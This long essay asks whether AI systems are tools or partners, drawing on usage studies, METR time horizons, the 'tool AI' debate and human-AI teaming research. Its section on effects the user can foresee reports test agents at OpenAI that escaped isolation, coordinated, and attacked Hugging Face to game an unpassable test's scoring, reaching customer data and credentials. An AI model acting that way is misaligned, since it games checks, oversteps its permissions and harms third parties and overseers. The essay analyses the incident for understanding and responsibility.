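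Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. The study left out sessions that ran without a person, so it probably understates overall delegation.

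Other figures don't show a steady move towards delegation. The Economic Index counts a conversation as "automated" if the user gives Claude a task with little further input. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that between November 2025 and February 2026, automation fell sharply on its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software, and collaborative use rose slightly in ordinary chats. The "automated" category also covers more than fully delegated work, because it includes exchanges in which a user asks for an email and then for a more casual version.

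Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint, Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, including Slack messages. It released stronger models during those months, so the rise may reflect greater ability as well as greater willingness to delegate to Claude.

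OpenAI estimates that 80.6% of sampled individual users of Codex, its coding agent, had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and that 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours (Axios, *AI agents are here for real this time*, 2026). A model estimated the times, and the sample covered 0.1% of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries. The percentages count anyone who made even one such request, so they don't measure the share of work that came from long requests. The Next Web reports that requests of eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026 while active users rose fivefold, so the number of long requests per active user roughly doubled.

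### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and had barely changed for months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

This rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. If better models alone had caused it, we would expect a jump after each release, so Anthropic concludes that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. That is reasonable, but the models may still have contributed a lot, because the graph shows a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden jump, and users may need weeks to learn what a new model can handle.

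Experienced users also supervised Claude Code differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Some of the difference may arise because people who dislike delegating stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

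Anthropic says its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. It cites an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with the 45 minutes that an agent spent running, but acknowledges that the comparison is loose. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and it comes from a test where mistakes have no real consequences.

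People's attention may also limit how much they hand over. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A long session can therefore involve little unattended work.

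### Advice and companionship

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations, dating from May 2024 to mid-2025. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of the messages, wanted ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task in 40%, and expressed views or feelings without seeking information or action in the remaining 11%. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and personal workout plans, was the most common topic.

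Companionship was much rarer, with 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% about games and role play. Another researcher had ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI after collecting examples from online posts and articles, but people may be more likely to write about unusual uses than ordinary ones. OpenAI's sample was incomplete too, because it left out users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in and deleted conversations. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would still be about 50 million messages a day.

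A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Expressive conversations had grown to roughly a fifth of the total in each country, and the share also rose among individual users, so newcomers can't account for all of the growth. Delegation of tasks did not grow. The expressive category includes any conversation in which users state views or feelings without asking for anything, so it isn't necessarily companionship. Still, the results suggest that increasing delegation among programmers is a poor guide to how other people's use is changing.

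### Three causes of a changed role

A provider can change a system's role by updating the product. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about images and other media have since increased to 7.8% of the total. Such use had been growing since the start of the year, so the release probably sped up that growth.

The provider can also build a different product around the same model. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. The median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt.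 When Anthropic compared only conversations that used its Sonnet models, a gap of 0.26 points remained. A better model can't explain that remaining gap, but the product may not have caused all of it, because people who want to delegate may choose Claude Code.

A business can give a general model a specific role after its release. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the shares of Anthropic's API traffic devoted to automated sales outreach and to automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled. Businesses, not Anthropic, decided that Claude should research potential customers or propose investments. Anthropic can see the requests but often not the rest of a business's system, so it can't tell whether anyone made the proposed investments.

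Users also find new uses on their own. Anthropic sells Claude Code as a coding agent, but writing and data analysis roughly doubled in seven months to about 20% of sessions. According to OpenAI, the number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold in companies' legal departments since February 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering, though the legal departments presumably started with very few users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people have tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a running total can never fall.

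A system's role can change even when its abilities do not, as Claude's does every week. About 35% of conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products are personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% at weekends, when people ask more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice.

| Change in role | Main cause | What had to change |
|---|---|---|
| People make more images with ChatGPT | Provider | Probably the system's abilities |
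| Claude writes a blog post from one prompt | Provider, and users who choose the agent | The software around the model |
| Claude monitors markets and proposes trades | Deployer | Software and access to data, and possibly the model |
| Lawyers take up a coding agent | Users | Often only the use |
| Claude gets more medical questions at weekends | Users | Only the use |

These causes often overlap. In June, OpenAI added connections to 62 business applications to Codex, which may have helped lawyers and salespeople adopt it. But OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the companies furthest ahead have the same models as others, and differ in how much work they delegate and the context and tools they give their agents. Some of that difference is systems gain, and the rest depends on what managers are willing to let an agent do.

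## The case for calling AI systems tools, and where new abilities strain it

People usually decide when an AI system takes on a new role. Lawyers started using a coding agent, for example, and businesses assigned Claude to monitor markets. Writers who call AI a tool think people should keep making these decisions. They claim that AI systems have no aims of their own, and usually add that calling them tools keeps the people who build and use them answerable for the results.

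### What the defenders claim

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim, made in a television interview, that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, finds three descriptions of AI in public debate: competitor, collaborator and tool. She rejects "competitor" because it treats humans as imperfect machines, and "collaborator" because collaboration requires parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility. An agent in her sense acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it. She argues that current machines can't do this, so people should set the goals and use AI as a means of reaching them.

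Shneiderman (2021), in *Human Centered AI*, comes to a similar view from the design of software. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative because they knew a user's interests. Shneiderman expects future technologies to be "supertools" and active appliances more often than teammates or partners. He gives the example of the digital camera, which uses a lot of AI but lets users take the picture they want. A good interface shows people what they can do, lets them choose, and makes the result predictable. He argues that people need to be able to anticipate the result because they, not the machine, are responsible for it. He blames stock-market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on designs that put machine autonomy first.

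The most developed version of the position is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

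The claim about aims and the claim about responsibility don't depend on each other. Employers answer for much of what their employees do at work, even though employees have aims of their own, so a society could also hold a company responsible for an AI system that had aims. A system without aims can still cause harm that nobody accepts responsibility for, if everyone involved can say they had no way of knowing. It may also be circular to argue that people are responsible for a system because it is a tool, if part of what "tool" means is that responsibility stays with people.

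The prescription that people should keep AI systems under their control, as tools, is hard to refute with examples. When a system escapes control, a defender can reply that people should have followed the prescription. The description of AI systems as tools is easier to test, because people expect a tool to have certain features, and we can check whether AI systems have them.

### A function set in advance

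Someone normally decides what a tool is for before anyone uses it. Emergent abilities challenge this if "emergent" means that the trainer never specified them. Developers trained models to predict the next word, and the models also learned arithmetic. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks. It doesn't matter here whether an ability appeared suddenly, because nobody chose it either way.

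A defender can reply that computers never had a fixed function either, since their makers build them to run programs that don't exist yet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort of programming a computer to do a new task. With machine learning, for instance, programmers only had to collect training examples instead of devising the logic for each task. Large language models have made a translation program almost trivial to build. On this account, the user of a language model still sets its function, but later and with less work.

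The education researcher Jon Dron suggests in *Just a metatool* that generative AI may not be a tool, but even he doesn't require a tool to have a function set in advance. He lists five attributes that a tool must have, and a thing meets the one concerning purpose if people either use it with a purpose or design it for one. A screwdriver that somebody uses to open a tin of paint meets that condition, even if the manufacturer never intended that use.

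This reply answers the literal requirement, but it needs a looser definition of a tool. On an ordinary computer, someone has to write a program for each new function, and that person knows roughly what the program does. A foundation model may already be able to perform the function before anyone has described or tested it, and the user who types the request may be the first to find out. The defender therefore has to replace "a function set in advance" with "a function that somebody sets". That is a reasonable definition, but under it people can no longer learn the system's limits from its maker's description.

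### No action until someone uses it

A model's weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Emergence, in any of its senses, doesn't directly change this, because it concerns what a model can do. Whether a system acts without a new request depends on how people have set it up.

A model needs more than the ability to plan to be an agent, although people often assume that planning is enough. Suppose a model can write an excellent plan for cutting a warehouse's heating bill. In a chat window, the plan is only text, and the manager can ignore it. To make the model an agent, someone has to give it a goal that lasts beyond one answer, such as keeping the bill below last year's. It also needs a scaffold that keeps returning the results to it, and permission to adjust the thermostats. The plan could be identical in both cases. If the manager withdraws the permission, the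 system goes back to giving advice.

The best-known measure of how well models carry out long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. The time horizon $h$ is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. For an early version of Mythos Preview, METR later reported at least 16 hours.

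A correction in March 2026 lowered these figures for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work that nobody checks. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 10 minutes.

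METR supplies the goal, the scaffold and the permissions in every test, which matters more for the dispute about tools. A long horizon shows that a model can often finish a long job it is given, but not that it would start one.

Defenders can add that many ordinary devices act for a long time after a single instruction. A thermostat may run for years on one setting, and nobody calls it a partner. But a thermostat can only turn the heating on or off, so its owner can predict almost everything it will do from the setting. Someone who instructs an agent to work for hours with internet access can predict much less about its individual steps. Somebody still has to start the agent, but that person chooses a smaller share of what it does.

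### The dispute over "tool AI"

The Singularity Institute, a research group, feared that a highly intelligent machine would pursue its goal at humanity's expense. In 2012, before today's language models existed, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the group for neglecting the question of whether people could simply keep powerful AI from acting. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* proposed building "tool AI" instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person but only displays the result and leaves the driver to decide whether to use it.

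He described tools and agents as working in two steps. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some objective. The agent then performs that action, while the tool reports the calculation in a form people can understand, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. As in the warehouse example, the calculation can be the same for both.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that a route is easy to check because people already know what matters about it. A plan to cure a disease could have too many consequences to list, and to select well which ones to show, the software would need an accurate model of what people care about. Tool AI was supposed to avoid that problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that a powerful search for solutions may find one that meets the stated criteria in a way nobody intended. If the software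 also managed its own search intelligently, it might begin to behave like an agent during the search.

These objections apply to Karnofsky's proposal even if everybody sticks to it. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people won't. An agent is more useful than a tool that must wait for a person, especially where speed matters, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data, computations and experiments has more ways to learn. Competition would therefore push developers and customers from tools to agents, even if they all considered tools safer.

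A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose an agent finishes a task in 10 minutes and a person needs 20 minutes to check it. A firm that checks everything spends 30 minutes on each task, while a rival that checks one task in ten averages 12. But if one unchecked task in 20 goes wrong and takes eight hours to repair, the rival's average rises to about 34 minutes, and the firm that checks everything is ahead. The rival keeps its advantage, however, if customers or strangers have to deal with its mistakes.

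Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of Gwern's argument. They say that requiring a person to approve every action usually makes automation much less valuable, so the person either approves actions without properly checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They rely instead on other forms of control, such as audits, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions and access only to what a task requires. They also expect careless companies to do badly in the market. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was heading for closure. They acknowledge that social media turned out differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular company's product.

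Evidence on how people use agents only partly supports Gwern. Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom than new users do, but the automated share of Anthropic's API traffic fell during the winter of 2025–26, and people still use chatbots largely for information and advice. Tools haven't disappeared, although competition seems to favour agents in programming, where users can often check the result by running it.

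Karnofsky also defines "tool" differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. He means a system that doesn't act, while they include systems that take many actions, as long as people can limit, monitor and stop them. An agent that works overnight under strict controls is a tool only by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition. Their definition is easier to apply to the systems companies now sell, but it means that whether an AI system is a tool depends on whether the controls work.

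### Effects that the user can foresee

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of tens of thousands of agents built on several of its models. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had assigned them the attack, and they recognised that it was outside their tasks. An error in the test had given many of the communicating agents impossible tasks, and they were trying to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

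The agents did get into Hugging Face's systems. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets and some internal credentials, though Hugging Face found no unauthorized software changes released to users. Dubach also stresses that the incident involved an agent system, not only a model, because the outcome depended on tools, permissions, network connections and monitoring, without which the ability to plan an attack would have had no effect.

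The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small fraction of the activity. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 covers only agents that had found the others. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, those 700 were at most 3.5% of all the agents OpenAI launched. The rest may never have had the opportunity to join, so neither figure measures how often an agent would join if invited.

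The sense of emergence that matters for foresight is late discovery. OpenAI knew its models had cyber skills because it was measuring them, but it evidently didn't expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves. The investigators report that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time could have missed what they could do as a group. The incident doesn't show that the behaviour appeared suddenly with scale, because nobody has published the same test on a series of smaller models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an unreleased research model, used internally with reduced safeguards.

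Defenders have replied that unforeseen effects are nothing new. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, wrote a program that copied itself from machine to machine to measure the size of the network. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled some 6,000 computers, about 10% of the internet at the time, even though it had no learned abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that "normal" doesn't mean predictable and that powerful technologies have often had social effects nobody could foresee.

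The Morris worm shows that a tool can have effects its maker didn't foresee. But researchers took it apart within a night and could see what it would do, because its behaviour followed from instructions a person had written. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in that way and list what it will do in a new situation. Morris didn't foresee the worm's effects because he hadn't checked his program well enough, but even careful checking of a model may leave a good deal unknown.

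The defenders also disagree about how avoidable the incident was. The Foundation for American Innovation uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", from his 1984 argument that complex systems will sometimes fail even under flawless management. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that known control methods would have prevented this incident. Their view gives much stronger grounds for holding OpenAI responsible, since it is harder to blame a company for an accident that even perfect management couldn't have avoided. Both views could be partly right if accidents in general are inevitable but this one was avoidable.

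Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that their original essay was too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They say they also underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They still think the incident supports their view that dangers will become visible gradually, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. One of the investigators is less reassured, and in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

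Unpredictability is a bigger problem for Shneiderman's version of the position, because he holds that people must be able to anticipate what their machines will do. By that standard, the agents were a bad design, and he could fairly say he had warned against putting autonomy first. That defends his advice about what to build better than it defends his forecast that supertools will be more common than autonomous teammates, because the forecast depends on what developers choose to build.

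### Whether the agents had aims of their own

The incident is also the hardest case so far for the claim that AI systems have no aims. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software like a person. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it regards AI systems as powerful tools that can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. The investigators' account fits this reading reasonably well, because the agents attacked in order to pass a test that OpenAI had given them.

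But the agents, rather than OpenAI, chose the means. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Some of them already believed they would be disqualified, so they may have thought they had little to lose. If forethought means choosing intermediate steps for the sake of a later result, these agents had it. Margaryan could answer that her definition also requires intention and self-reflection in a fuller sense, and that dividing up work doesn't establish either. Counting the agents' messages is unlikely to settle whether they had these capacities.

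Nothing in the investigation requires us to think that the agents had a final aim that didn't come from people. But they did adopt intermediate aims that nobody had assigned, including some that OpenAI would have forbidden. The descriptive claim still holds if it concerns only final aims. This narrower claim is less reassuring than "it's only a tool" suggests, because a company that suffers a break-in has little reason to care which kind of aim led to it.

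### Responsibility that stays with people

Emergence, in any of its senses, does not move responsibility from a person to a machine. It can weaken the case against a particular person, though, because blame often depends on what that person specified or could have known. A maker can say that it never trained the system for the behavior in question, and a user can say that the instructions didn't mention it.

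The defenders would fix responsibility in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that policymakers should make this clear. The Morris case is an encouraging precedent for holding someone responsible for a program that did what nobody wanted. A Cornell commission found that Morris probably hadn't intended the chaos, but that his design showed a "reckless disregard" for the consequences. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and it can be held responsible for that choice even if it didn't foresee the attack. Further incidents should also be easier to foresee, because OpenAI has since disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

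Calling an AI system a tool doesn't settle who is responsible for the harm it causes. The label can help a developer avoid responsibility as easily as it can keep the developer answerable. If someone hits a neighbour with a hammer, we blame the attacker, not the shop that sold the hammer. A company that calls its model "just a tool" could use the same reasoning to blame its customers, even when only the company could have tested the model.

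A person can also be responsible in name only. If agents write more than an employee can read, requiring the employee to approve everything gives the employee little control. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer limits and monitoring to constant approval, partly for this reason. They argue that control can contain the risk without alignment, which means making the model itself less inclined to take harmful actions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. If that criticism is right, people could remain fully responsible for systems they cannot restrain.

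A victim also has to be able to find out who is responsible. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, and learned the answer only when OpenAI came forward. Shneiderman has proposed activity logs for AI systems, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, so that investigators can reconstruct a failure. Such logs would have been useful here, but only OpenAI would have held them, and Hugging Face would still have needed to know whom to ask.

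## The case for calling AI systems partners, and what happens when people work that way

Margaryan won't call AI a collaborator because she thinks collaboration requires parties of similar status. Researchers who use words such as "partner" and "teammate" usually require less. They look at what the two sides do for each other, which is easier to check than status. They disagree mainly about whether a partner must also have a mind and something to lose.

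### What a partner has to do

Yan (2025), in *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate*, takes the criteria from research on students who learn in groups. By these criteria, collaborators share a goal, build a common understanding of the problem, encourage one another's contributions and are accountable for their own part. Yan also sorts AI systems into four levels by how much initiative they take. An "adaptive instrument" only carries out commands. A "proactive assistant" makes unprompted suggestions, which the student can accept or reject. A "co-learner" works on part of the problem and negotiates over who does what. A "peer collaborator" has a lasting persona and point of view, and may argue against the group to make its members think harder.

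Taking initiative doesn't make an AI system a partner unless it also shares a goal with the people it works with. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took plenty of initiative, but OpenAI didn't want the attack, so the agents were closer to being partners with one another than with OpenAI.

*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a "thought partner" as a system that understands the person it works with, including that person's goals, mistaken beliefs and limited time. The person can also understand the system, and both work from an accurate, shared picture of the task. A programming assistant that only completes lines of code falls well short of this. A good partner would work out what the programmer is trying to build, allow for what the programmer doesn't know, and explain why the code behaves as it does.

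Collins and colleagues want developers to build this understanding explicitly, partly with a method called Bayesian theory of mind. The system assigns a probability to each goal the person might have, and updates the probabilities whenever the person acts:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{action}\mid g)\,P(g)}.$$

Suppose an editor asks an assistant to shorten a report. The assistant initially considers it equally likely that the editor wants to meet a page limit or to make the report easier for executives to read. It cuts a technical table, and the editor puts the table back. If editors do that 60% of the time when they only have a page limit to meet, and 10% of the time when they are writing for executives, the probability that the editor's goal is to meet a page limit rises from 50% to 86%. The assistant should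 then look for cuts elsewhere.

Collins and colleagues prefer this to relying on whatever understanding a language model picks up from its training text, because they worry that abilities which arise as by-products will be brittle. Such abilities are emergent in the sense that nobody specified them. But the AI teammates people have worked with so far are mostly language models with added instructions and software, so their grasp of what people want is largely emergent in this sense.

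### Whether AI can become part of a person's mind

Another argument for partnership comes from philosophy. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He always carries it, consults it without hesitation and trusts its contents. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his mind.

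Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026), in *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, apply this idea to AI. They call an AI system a cognitive partner when it meets four "coupling conditions":

- **Reliability:** the system is available whenever the person needs it.
- **Integration:** the person builds its outputs into their own reasoning without redoing all the work.
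- **Automatic endorsement:** the person accepts its outputs by default and checks them occasionally, as people do with their own memories.
- **Reciprocal adaptation:** the person adjusts to the system, and the person's directions shape what it produces.

They argue that when all four conditions hold, asking whether the person or the AI had a thought is as arbitrary as asking which part of the brain had it. They accept that a statistics package also meets some of these conditions, so tools and partners differ in degree. But they think a language model goes much further because it produces arguments that nobody programmed.

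Even if this is right, "partner" may not be the right word. Otto's notebook became part of Otto, not his colleague. A colleague can disagree with him, but that is of little use if he endorses whatever the colleague says. The argument may show that AI can be more closely bound up with a person than an ordinary tool, but it leaves no second party to share responsibility, so the person would presumably answer for everything produced with the AI.

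Automatic endorsement is also riskier with a language model than with a notebook. Otto wrote his entries himself, while a model can give its user a false statement that the user has never seen. Ayodele and colleagues recognise that students may overestimate AI, so they want schools to teach "orchestration", which includes deciding when to use AI and how far to trust it. They also warn of "fluent incompetence", in which a student produces polished work with AI but couldn't do it alone. Such a student has little basis for deciding which outputs to accept.

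### Whether models understand people, or themselves

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside. Someone with theory of mind will say that she expects chocolate.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 new tasks of this sort in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024). Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model solved a task only if it got all eight right. Older models solved none, two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

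The all-or-nothing rule probably exaggerates the jump, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues gave. If errors on the eight versions were independent, a model would need to get about 82% of them right to solve 20% of the tasks, and about 96% to solve 75%. The improvement is still real, but much less abrupt when measured by the share of versions the model gets right.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) raises a different objection. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman changed details of the standard stories and gave them to GPT-3.5. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, so that the woman could see the popcorn, the model still answered that she would expect chocolate. It may have learned the usual pattern of such stories, which are common in psychology texts, without learning that people believe what they see. Kosinski's control versions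 partly answer this objection, since a model that always gave the standard answer would fail them, but they can't rule out every shortcut.

*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) used a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas. Follow-up questions suggested that this was because it was reluctant to commit to a conclusion, not because it couldn't draw one. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The tests also consist of direct questions about invented characters, whereas a partner has to notice without being asked that someone's beliefs matter, while both of them are busy with something else.

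Partnership also requires a system to explain its role in the work accurately. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers recorded the model's pattern of internal activity for a concept, then added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. They asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, even at the most favourable injection strength and place in the network. It rarely reported an injected thought when there was none, so the successes were unlikely to be guesses.

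This is evidence that a model can sometimes, but not reliably, report on its own internal state. Detecting an artificial signal is also different from correctly explaining an ordinary decision. For now, a log of what a system did is better evidence than its own account of why it did it.

### An AI system compared with a human teammate

A system might bring some of the benefits of a partner even if it understands people imperfectly. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, which covered 776 professionals in the working paper and 791 in the published version.

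In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, the participants developed solutions to real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which group a proposal came from rated its quality from 1 to 10. The table shows how far each group's average rating was above that of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations.

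| Group | Proposals | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 |
| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also seems to have provided some of the expertise a colleague would bring. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. People who used AI reported more enthusiasm, energy and excitement.

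The results for pairs are less encouraging. Pairs with AI scored about 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). Among those who had AI, pairs scored only 0.02 higher than individuals. The experiment didn't include proposals written by AI alone, so we can't tell how much people improved on what the chatbot would have produced. The AI groups also had an hour of training in how to prompt the chatbot for this kind of work, which may have helped them with the task itself.

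"Teammate" here describes the benefits people got, not the role the system played. The participants took the initiative and the chatbot responded to their prompts, so by the definitions of tool and partner used so far, it was a tool that could replace some of a partner's contribution.

### Better than people alone, but worse than the best

Collins and colleagues say that a thought partnership should achieve more than the sum of its parts. To test this, a researcher has to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Let $M_H$, $M_A$ and $M_{HA}$ be their average scores, and $s$ the standard deviation. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, the two comparisons are

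$$g_{\text{person}} = \frac{M_{HA}-M_H}{s}, \qquad g_{\text{best}} = \frac{M_{HA}-\max(M_H, M_A)}{s}.$$

A positive $g_{\text{person}}$ means that AI helped the person, but only a positive $g_{\text{best}}$ means that the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers.

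| Comparison | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.53 means that the average person with AI outperforms about 70% of people without it. But in both analyses, the person and the AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

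An invented example shows how a person can benefit from AI and still make its results worse. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 cases in 100 correctly and an AI system diagnoses 85. If the doctor overrules the system in 20 cases picked roughly at random, the pair will get about 68 of the other 80 right and 14 of the 20. The total of 82 is much better than the doctor's score alone, but worse than the system's. Suppose instead that the doctor can recognise many of the system's mistakes, so that 10 of the 20 overruled cases are ones it got wrong. If the doctor still gets 14 of the 20 right, the pair's total rises to 89. The doctor is no better at medicine in this second scenario but understands the system better, which is one of the conditions Collins and colleagues set.

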